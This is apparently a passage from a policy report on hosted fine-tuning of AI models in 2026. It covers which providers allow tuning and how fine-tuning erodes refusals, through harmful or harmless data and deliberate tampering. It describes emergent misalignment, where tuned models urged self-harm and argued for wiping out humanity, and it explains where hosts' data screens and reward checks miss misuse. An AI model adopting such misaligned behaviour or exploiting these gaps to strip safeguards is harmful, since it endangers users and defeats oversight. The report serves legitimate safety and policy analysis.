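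Permanence is harder to judge, because a hosted model seems permanent until the host retires it. An adapter is no use without its base model, and adding it to a newer one would produce nonsense even if the matrices were the same size. OpenAI's tuned models therefore stop working when the company retires their base models. The insurer could still use its data and tests after that, but it would have to tune a new model on its old letters, pay for the training again, and check all forty categories for new mistakes. Sometimes the loss would be small, because the newer base model might sort letters well enough with only a prompt. It can be serious for a researcher, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that no longer runs.

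The larger risk is dependence on one company's decisions. A host can raise prices, change its rules or stop offering fine-tuning, and a government can order it to withdraw a model. When Anthropic introduced its retention rule, customers used to zero retention initially had to choose between accepting the rule and staying with older models. A contract can give customers more notice, but without the weights they still have no copy of the model to run when the notice expires.

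Some hosts let customers leave with a working model. Thinking Machines, for example, fine-tunes open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama on its servers and lets customers download the trained weights to use elsewhere. It gives away nothing it was protecting, because anyone can already obtain the base models. A company that keeps its base model private cannot make the same offer without giving up control of that model. Customers who want hosted training and the option to take the model elsewhere therefore depend on some other developer having published a model good enough for the job.

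## Which frontier models can be fine-tuned through a host today?

Of the three companies with the strongest models, only Google still lets new customers fine-tune recent models. OpenAI is closing its service, and the only Claude model that Anthropic is known to have opened to fine-tuning is from 2024. Google has announced fine-tuning for its Gemini 3 models but not for Gemini 4, the series it released in October and November 2026. Most of the other hosts fine-tune open-weight models, and some of them give the customer the fine-tuned weights.

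Customers had a better choice a year earlier. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what eight developers let outsiders do with their models. Three offered hosted tuning of closed models. OpenAI offered supervised tuning of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and reinforcement tuning of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. All four date from April 2025, just under four months before GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time of the comparison. Anthropic offered Claude 3 Haiku through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Google offered five Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute listed as Google's leading model. So a major developer has already let ordinary customers tune its leading model, and there was no basic technical obstacle to doing so.

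In the comparison, the other five developers had no such service. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their leading models, while xAI and Alibaba had published the weights of only their less capable models.

### OpenAI opens its service, then closes it

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without going through its staff. By April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, very roughly a hundred each, so many were probably trial runs. OpenAI added GPT-4o on 20 August 2024, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). It added GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in 2025.

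OpenAI then stopped adding models to the list, although it kept releasing new ones. In May 2026 a customer complained in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, that supervised tuning was available only for the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement tuning only for o4-mini. By then, OpenAI's newest models were in the GPT-5.5 generation.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to new jobs in three stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job from starting one. On 2 July it extended this restriction to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027.

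Existing tuned models last only as long as their base models, which OpenAI is retiring quickly. OpenAI's list of retirements, *Deprecations*, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. o4-mini was the only model open to reinforcement tuning, so its retirement also ends that method. OpenAI recommends newer base models as replacements, but customers cannot tune them and have to steer them with prompts instead.

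On 14 October OpenAI added GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both to the list, with a shutdown date of 14 January 2027. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will be able to use it for about a week. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It gives no reason on the list for the shorter notice. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown, but OpenAI's API will have no tuned models left for anyone else.

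### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI gave its reasons in an email to developers, and *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the main passage. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The passage does not mention misuse.

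Everything else about the motive is guesswork by outsiders. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another forum thread, a customer wondered whether the company wanted to save money. Someone in the earlier thread suspected a shortage of processors and thought tuning might return once OpenAI's new data centres were running. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant quoted by Sawers, thinks fine-tuning works but requires too much money, time and risk from vendors and customers compared with better prompts and tools. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. Voss thinks a few companies with their own training teams, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while everyone else works on the software around the model. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for that kind of work, so the article's emphasis suits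 its publisher. None of the people quoted in the article suggests that OpenAI was worried about misuse.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since the studies of when customers need fine-tuning found the clearest gains in small models. But it is weaker as evidence about demand. By May 2026 a customer could prompt GPT-5.5 or tune GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old. Many would choose to prompt GPT-5.5, but that doesn't show how many would have paid to tune it if OpenAI had allowed it. Google was meanwhile adding models to its own tuning service, which it would be unlikely to do if customers had lost interest.

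### The same models on Microsoft's servers

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Foundry platform, with its own safety checks and retirement dates. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, lists the dates as of February. Existing customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026 and run the tuned models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's own shutdown. Anyone new to tuning these two models had to start by 31 March 2026.

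The terms for GPT-4.1, its smaller versions and o4-mini were more generous. Microsoft allows training until it retires the base model, and tuned models then run for another year. Under that schedule, a customer who lost access to a tuned o4-mini on OpenAI's API in October could still have used one on Foundry.

davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two GPT-4o models. That is a lot of use for models from 2024, though a few very large customers could account for most of it. The February list had nothing newer than April 2025, so Foundry gave customers more time with OpenAI's old models without giving them access to tune its new ones.

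### Google's Flash models

Before Google Cloud opened any Gemini 3 model to fine-tuning, a company running tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models in its product asked on Google's developer forum what it should do when the base model shut down (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). At the time, Google planned to shut it down on 17 June 2026. That summer, Google Cloud opened Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.5 Flash to tuning as a preview. Both belong to the faster, cheaper part of the range, so the company still had no tunable successor to Pro.

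The service has since grown. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that supervised tuning became generally available on 19 October for those two models and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and on 20 November for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google has let customers reserve capacity for tuned Gemini 3 models since the summer and run them from its global servers since early November. Businesses care about these features when they put a model into a product, and Google would have little reason to add them if it planned to close the service.

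Reinforcement tuning is more limited. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists only Gemini 3.5 Flash, with training in one US region. The customer supplies prompts and a grader. Google trains a LoRA adapter on the grader's scores and runs the tuned model from an endpoint (an address for requests) in the customer's project. The customer can also start with supervised tuning and then continue with reinforcement tuning.

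The customer uses the tuned Gemini model through an endpoint and never receives the weights. The tuned model costs 1.5 times as much to use as the base model, so tuning lowers running costs only if it reduces usage, measured at base prices, by more than a third. A company that shortened its prompts by 80%, as Indeed did, would pay 30% of what it used to pay for prompts (0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3). A company that tuned a model for accuracy and left its prompts unchanged would pay 50% more.

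Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and opened it to tuning eleven weeks later. It released Gemini 4 Argon in between, and three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November. Google Cloud's release notes for the Gemini 4 models detail prices, file types and response lengths but do not mention tuning. Tuning may come later, as it did for Gemini 3.

A technical difficulty could also be slowing it down. Recent models write out their reasoning, or "thinking", before they answer. Supervised examples usually contain only the answer, so a model trained on them learns to skip the reasoning. For the Gemini 2.5 generation, Google Cloud therefore advised customers to turn thinking off, or set it to its lowest level, when using a tuned model. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon reject requests for minimal thinking, and according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), users of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's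 leading model, can't turn it off at all. Training such a model on answers alone may lose much of what makes it good. Reinforcement tuning avoids the problem because the model keeps its own reasoning and learns from the score. This explanation is an inference that Google's documentation doesn't state, but it would help explain why supervised tuning has been limited to the lighter models.

### Amazon's Nova, and Claude on Bedrock

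Amazon lets customers change a closed model more extensively than any other large host does, through its Nova Forge programme for Amazon's own Nova models.

Nova Forge, as AWS describes it, lets a customer start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through its original training, whereas an ordinary tuning service starts from the finished model. Companies with a lot of unlabelled text can start at the pre-training stage, when the model learns new subjects most easily, and those with less can start later. At each stage they can mix in data that Amazon has selected, so that the model keeps its general abilities while it learns the customer's field.

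This partly meets the need that led Harvey to OpenAI's staff, since a customer can add a large body of knowledge as well as a style or format. Nova Forge also offers supervised and reinforcement tuning. In reinforcement tuning, the customer's own systems can supply the scores over an API, so a chemistry company could use its simulator to grade the model's proposals.

The customers that AWS quotes are pleased, but a vendor is likely to quote pleased customers. Reddit is replacing several content-moderation models with one. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, tuned Nova 2 Lite on its own code and reports that the tuned model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at producing equivalent function calls and by 16 at writing new code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5. The comparison supports tuning a modest model for a private codebase, which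 no general model will have seen, but it doesn't show that Nova is near the frontier.

AWS promises that "Every model you build stays yours" and that tuned models stay in the customer's own AWS account, a private area of Amazon's cloud where the customer decides which of its staff can use the model. This gives the customer more control than receiving only a model name to use in requests, but neither promise covers moving Nova's weights to another company's servers.

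Anthropic's part in this market is small. In May 2026 Sawers listed Claude on Bedrock among the managed tuning services still open to businesses. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute had found that the model available for tuning there was Claude 3 Haiku, which it described as older and smaller. It is unclear whether Bedrock still accepts tuning jobs for that model in December. Even if it does, this adds little access to the frontier, because Claude 3 Haiku came out in March 2024, 32 months before Claude Fable 5.2.

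### Tinker and the open-weight hosts

Thinking Machines took the opposite approach from a service with a fixed menu. Its Tinker service gives customers four basic operations and leaves the rest to them. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) names them as sample, forward_backward, optim_step and save_state. A customer who wants to train a model to use a company's search tool might combine them like this:

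1. The customer's program picks some questions and calls sample, and the model on Tinker's servers writes several answers to each.
2. The program tries the answers out on the customer's own machines and scores them.
3. It sends the answers back with numbers based on the scores and calls forward_backward, which works out how each trainable weight should change.
4. It calls optim_step to make the change, then returns to the first step with new questions.
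5. From time to time it calls save_state, so that it can resume from that point.

The customer controls the data, the scoring, the loss and the order of training steps, while Tinker supplies the processors and handles failures. Researchers can therefore use a new method before any host offers it as a built-in option. One example is self-distillation fine-tuning, developed at MIT, in which expert demonstrations guide a model as it learns from its own answers. On a test of tool use, the method raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 42.9% to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

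This freedom makes it harder for a host to check a training job. The insurer's letters arrive as one file, which the host can read before training begins. Tinker receives examples in batches during training and doesn't need to see the program that scores them. It could still inspect each batch, but it would have to judge the job from separate batches.

Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker with 14 Qwen and Llama models. In Tinker's first year, it added more than 20 from Qwen, Nemotron, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss, along with its own open-weight model, Inkling. The models range from 4 billion to 1 trillion weights. Several could be fine-tuned on the day their developers released them, while Gemini 3.8 Flash could be fine-tuned eleven weeks after its release.

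Crusoe, a cloud company, offers a service closer to OpenAI's old one, but for open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), Crusoe returns the finished weights in a standard file format. The customer can run them on Crusoe's servers or download and run them anywhere.

Crusoe can vet a customer and inspect the data before training, but once the customer downloads the weights, Crusoe can't filter requests, keep records or withdraw the model. This is technically hosted fine-tuning, but it protects the public about as much as renting out the computers would.

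Snowflake, a data-storage company, also tunes only open-weight models, and its *Cortex Training* offers supervised and reinforcement tuning in a public preview. But *Cortex Trainingの概要*, the Japanese version of the announcement, specifies that the data and weights stay inside Snowflake's managed environment. Snowflake presents this as a way for businesses to govern their own models. It would also let Snowflake monitor how customers use the models, though a customer who objected could download the same base model and tune it again elsewhere.

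The large cloud companies also offer hosted fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1, with a choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. AWS offers the same fine-tuning tools for Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen as for Ergo, an Amazon model for software engineering. AWS advertises that a Qwen model with 14 billion weights beat two Claude models at analysing energy markets after training on 86,000 examples.

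### How far the tunable models are behind

| Host | Newest models open to tuning | Methods | Can the customer take the weights away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active customers until 6 January 2027 | Supervised | No |
| Microsoft Foundry (February 2026) | GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | Supervised; reinforcement for o4-mini | No |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Supervised; reinforcement for Gemini 3.5 Flash only | No |
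| Amazon Nova Forge | Nova | Continued pre-training, supervised, reinforcement | Not promised |
| Anthropic, through Bedrock (May 2026) | Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | No |
| Tinker | Open-weight models with up to 1 trillion weights | Whatever the customer can program | Yes |
| Crusoe | Selected open-weight models | Training on an uploaded dataset | Yes |
| Snowflake | Open-weight models | Supervised, reinforcement | Weights stay with Snowflake |

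Release dates roughly measure how far tunable models trail the best ones. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI's newest tunable models were under four months older than its best model. GPT-4.1 is now 19 months older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin dates to 17 November 2026. Google had no gap in 2025. Gemini 3.8 Flash is only ten weeks older than Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's new frontier models, but it comes from a cheaper tier, so the dates understate the difference in ability.

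Hosted tuning in late 2026 therefore serves mainly open-weight models and second-tier closed models. The best counterexample is Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent closed model that any paying business can tune. Private deals may be another exception. OpenAI's notice applies to its self-serve platform, and the company has previously built custom models with selected customers such as Harvey. A large company might still negotiate a similar deal for a leading model without the public knowing.

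This weakens the case for hosting as it works today, since few services let customers tune a model that is better than any they could download. Someone Tinker turned away would still find it hard to tune a trillion-parameter model alone, because of the hardware it requires.

If the insurer had tuned GPT-4.1 mini to sort its letters, it would now have until 14 January to replace it. It could write a long prompt for GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends, and test whether that model sorts letters into the forty categories correctly. It could tune Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same letters, pay Google's higher price for tuned models, and expect to tune a replacement when Google retires that model. Or it could have Crusoe tune an open-weight model and keep the tuned weights itself, so that no supplier could retire the model.

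## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safeguards?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. During its original training, a model learns to refuse dangerous requests, and that behaviour depends on the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic. Fine-tuning on a customer's data changes those weights, or adds an adapter that changes their effect, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect the refusals. Filters that the host runs around the model are separate programs, so fine-tuning doesn't change them.

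A customer can accidentally remove a model's safeguards by training it on harmless data. Training on flawed data, such as data containing bad advice, can make a model behave badly on subjects the data never covered. Some people also remove refusals on purpose. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accidental from malicious tampering by the person's intent. Intent should affect how a host treats a customer, but the host can't observe it directly, and an honest customer's model may be as unsafe as a dishonest one's.

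### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had released for download. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

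Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred raised it to 80%. The training examples did not overlap with the test, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. The researchers concluded in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), that the training had mostly removed guardrails from abilities the models already had. Data with no openly harmful content could have much the same effect.

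Qi and colleagues then trained both models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate differs from the earlier one because each test used the standing instructions that went with its training data.) Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, and carelessly chosen training settings weakened the safeguards further.

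The policy brief argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer in risk to an open one than regulators assumed. This fits what happened to the trained refusals, but it is less convincing about risk as a whole, because a host can still filter the tuned model's answers or shut the model down. The experiments also tested one company's checks in 2023, and the researchers told OpenAI about the results before publishing them.

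### Harmless data and newer models

Later studies have found accidental losses of safeguards in newer models too. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models to act as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained models on maths problems and on turning plain-language questions into database queries. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests before and after training on harmless data. The studies used different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

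| Model | Where the tuning ran | Harmless data | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Host | General instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | Host | Coding-agent tasks | 30.1% | 42.0% | Hahm and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Host | Coding-agent tasks | 50.2% | 77.8% | Hahm and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Researchers' machines | Database queries | 1.5% | 28.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
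| Mistral-7B | Researchers' machines | Database queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Researchers' machines | Database queries | 12.1% | 27.0% | Zhang and colleagues |

The last three rows show results after five passes through the data. After twenty passes, Llama's rate reached 45%. Fine-tuning on maths did less damage, raising the same model's rate to 7.6% after five passes and 14.5% after twenty, but the maths set was several times smaller.

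In the agent tests, part of the rise may come from greater skill rather than fewer refusals. GPT-4o-mini refused 40% of the harmful tasks before training and 37% afterwards, but its success on ordinary tasks rose from 41% to 70%, so it may have become better at finishing whatever it attempted. Gemini-2.0-flash changed in both respects, with refusals falling from 20% to 3%. An agent that becomes more skilful can do more harm even if it refuses as often as before, and a test that counts only refusals would miss this.

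Not every study finds a lasting loss of safeguards. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions after each pass through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common again. Both models with 8 billion weights ended about as safe as they began, while a smaller Llama ended less safe and a smaller Qwen safer. Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error, because models trained on multiple-choice questions answered the safety questions with a single letter, and the classifier labelled many of these letters unsafe.

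That study included Llama-3.1-8B, which deteriorated steadily in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different training data, test questions and judges, any of which could explain the disagreement. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, that trivial changes to the set-up could produce surprisingly different safety results. Fine-tuning has accidentally weakened safeguards in too many models to dismiss the effect, but nobody can yet predict how large it will be for a particular customer's job.

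### Why refusals give way

The insurer's training file contains thousands of examples of the model following instructions and none of it refusing. According to *DataShield* (2026), training on harmless data like this makes a model more likely to comply with requests of every kind, but doesn't damage its ability to recognise harm.

Small changes can matter because refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. In Hahm and colleagues' web-browsing test, all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals began with "I cannot". After tuning, the model was much more likely to open with words that started the task, and it then continued with the task. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys related findings that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and relies on a small share of the weights.

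Zhang and colleagues add a geometric explanation. Write L_s for the model's loss on refusing harmful requests and L_t for its loss on the customer's task, with lower values better in both cases. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η∇L_t, where ∇L_t is the gradient of the task loss. To a first approximation, this changes the safety loss by

ΔL_s ≈ −η (∇L_s · ∇L_t)

If the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so a training step that lowers the task loss raises the safety loss. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients often conflict in this way. Each step does little damage, but the damage can add up over the many steps of a job. They also found that the safety gradients lie in only a few of the many directions in which the weights can move, which suggests that a host could try to protect those directions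 during training.

### Flawed data and emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a fine-tuned model gave harmful responses even when users hadn't asked for them, on subjects unrelated to its training. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, describes Betley's training data as 6,000 requests for Python programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

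*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model in Betley's study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how often the problem appears.

Betley's controls make other explanations of the result less likely. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect also largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the flawed code as material for a security course. The code was nearly identical to the original training data, but the assistant was now helping a student instead of deceiving a customer.

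#### Which models show it

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the experiment through hosted services and scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after training on insecure code, but scored 93.6 after training on secure code. GPT-4o fell from 93.2 to 67.7 after training on insecure code. Two large Qwen models tuned on Tinker fell to 61.0 and 53.5, but secure code also lowered their scores, to 82.1 and 83.5, so some of the drop came from fine-tuning in general. None of the four models got detectably worse on a test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1 is one of the models OpenAI's remaining customers can still tune.

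Wang and colleagues produced the same effect as insecure code by fine-tuning on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Correct answers in the same fields did not cause it. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and they are harder to spot by reading the data. The effect also appeared in reinforcement fine-tuning when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

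Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code causes misalignment much less reliably in open-weight models. They trained twelve such models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Larger models were more susceptible overall, with a correlation of 0.67.

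Domingues and colleagues, who trained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets, found no clear relationship with size. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that goes from 20% to 60% has worsened by 40 points out of a possible 80, so it scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes are hard to interpret, because Ministral also lost general ability, which can look like misalignment, and the adapters may have applied to too little of Qwen's unusual architecture to change the model much.

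The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the largest model in Domingues and colleagues' study had 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect. On Betley's eight questions, insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models. Most of the damage came from other datasets. Average refusal rates changed by no more than about six percentage points in any model, so a host that tested only refusals could easily miss emergent misalignment.

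Fine-tuning data can also have broad effects even after harmful examples are removed. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model leaked information in 4.6% of agent tests before fine-tuning and in about 24% after fine-tuning on flawed records of tool use. Removing the harmful actions from those records made no meaningful difference. Fine-tuning on records that were harmless from the start still raised the rate to 15.5%, so part of the increase was an unintended effect of the training itself.

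#### Explanations

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) sets out the leading explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text, and later training brings out one of them, a helpful assistant. An assistant that slips security flaws into a customer's code resembles someone malicious or sarcastic, so training on that code strengthens those traits, and the model then shows them on other subjects too.

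Experiments on models' internals support this. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it in the tuned models reduced their misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a similar pattern throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such patterns in four open-weight models to web pages about villains and domination.

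But training on those human-written pages did not reliably cause the effect, while training on artificial questions and answers based on them did. Wang and colleagues also saw little broad misalignment after training on natural human text. A customer that trains a model on its own staff's imperfect records may therefore run less risk than one that uses flawed answers written by another model, though neither study tested ordinary business records.

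Other researchers emphasise the training process. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in runs where misalignment appeared, models had already learned 93% of the task on average, so they blame training for too long. Costa and Vicente think the model also becomes worse at keeping characters distinct and consistent. These accounts could all be partly right, since they cover different aspects of the problem, such as what changes and when. Domingues and colleagues point out that each rests on different data and models, so nobody has yet tested them properly against one another.

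### Deliberate removal

*TamperBench* measures how well refusals survive when somebody tries to remove them. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, two of which used only harmless data. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 training set-ups to find the most damaging one. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing.

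The researchers counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because careless tampering can badly damage a model. Without this limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged would be much less useful to a criminal, even if it agreed to every request.

Every model failed against at least one kind of tampering, with a worst score above 0.74. The models included five versions of Llama that researchers had trained to resist tampering. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. A few trials with larger models gave similar results, including 0.93 for a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

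Differences between model families were smaller. Post-trained Qwen3 models usually resisted tampering somewhat better than the base models. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models did slightly worse, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied, not because they refused less. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before tampering, so it had fewer safeguards to lose. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Even the 0.35 comes from a search for the most damaging set-up, so it overstates what a typical honest customer would experience.

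### What carries over to a hosted model

*TamperBench* assumes that the attacker has the weights and can change anything, but a customer of a hosted service has less freedom. One of the nine kinds of tampering interferes with the model's internal calculations while it runs, which a customer can't do through an ordinary API. A host may block the other eight, and can limit the number of attempts and the choice of settings. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only setting they could control was the number of passes through the training data. The *TamperBench* scores therefore show what can happen after a model's weights are public, and are a pessimistic estimate for a hosted model.

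There is less evidence from closed models, but it is more relevant. It includes the 2023 results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the agent tests of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, and the insecure-code experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In those cases, training on a host's servers did not by itself preserve the safeguards. These models are all old now, and none of the studies tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash, so its resistance to accidental damage is still unknown.

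### Testing the model that customers will use

A developer's safety tests cover the base model, so a good result is only weak evidence about a version that a customer has since changed. The host needs to test each tuned model, compare it with the base model under the same conditions, and repeat the test after further training. Besides measuring refusals, the host should ask the model questions far from the customer's subject and, if the model will use tools, give it trial tasks. This is a lot of testing for a service as popular as OpenAI's was.

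Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers probably don't know that their tuned models are less safe. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that tunes a chatbot for secondary-school pupils and trusts the refusals that came with the base model. The company's tests would cover the lessons, and might show an improvement even if the chatbot had become less safe. The insurer could make the same mistake by checking only its forty categories. The mistake would matter little while the model sorted letters for staff, but much more if the insurer later let it talk to policyholders.

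A host can stop a dishonest customer by refusing the fine-tuning job or closing the account. An honest customer whose harmless data has damaged the model's safeguards needs a warning about what changed and a way to get a safe model that still does the task.

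## What can the host check, and how well do the checks work?

A host can look for misuse of its fine-tuning service by screening the training data, testing the tuned model before anyone uses it, filtering requests and answers, and reviewing an account's activity over time. If it finds misuse, it can suspend the model or the customer. The first two checks can prevent harm, but the host has to infer what the model will do. With the last two, the host observes real use, but some of the harm may already have happened. Microsoft documents the whole sequence for the OpenAI models it hosts.

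### Screening the data and the reward

Before training starts, Microsoft automatically checks the uploaded file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If the check finds any of these above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job. It doesn't publish the severity level, and customers can't change it.

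OpenAI screens a file when the customer starts a job with it. Large files take longer, but a file that has passed can be used again without delay. According to its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI screens both training and test data.

A screen like this checks the content of the text, not the customer's purpose. The insurer's letters describe car crashes, assaults and suicides, so the screen could reject them for violence or self-harm even though the model only learns to sort them. None of Microsoft's four categories obviously covers fraud, malware or bad financial advice. The insecure code that made GPT-4o malicious in Betley's study contained no violence or hate.

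Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, give some idea of how often such a screen misses harmful data and flags harmless data. They took training data for eight kinds of deliberate misuse from earlier research and ran it through OpenAI's public moderation model, a classifier for harmful text. The classifier flagged nothing in most of the eight datasets. But it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset from Nvidia, including a passage that began by calling death "a funny thing".

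Reinforcement fine-tuning needs a different check because the uploaded file may contain only questions, and the grader determines what the model learns from them. OpenAI has customers build graders from a few types, such as an exact text comparison, a similarity score, a short program, or another model with written scoring instructions. OpenAI can read any of these before training begins. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists what customers could not use, including human graders, other companies' models, and programs too demanding for OpenAI's sandbox. These limits frustrate researchers, but they also make the reward easy to inspect.

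Other hosts have given up that advantage. Nova Forge accepts scores from the customer's own systems, and Tinker's customers can score answers on their own machines. In both cases the host sees the model's answers and their scores, but not the rule that produced the scores. The host could try to work out the rule by comparing high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, but this is slower and less certain than reading it.

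### Testing the tuned model

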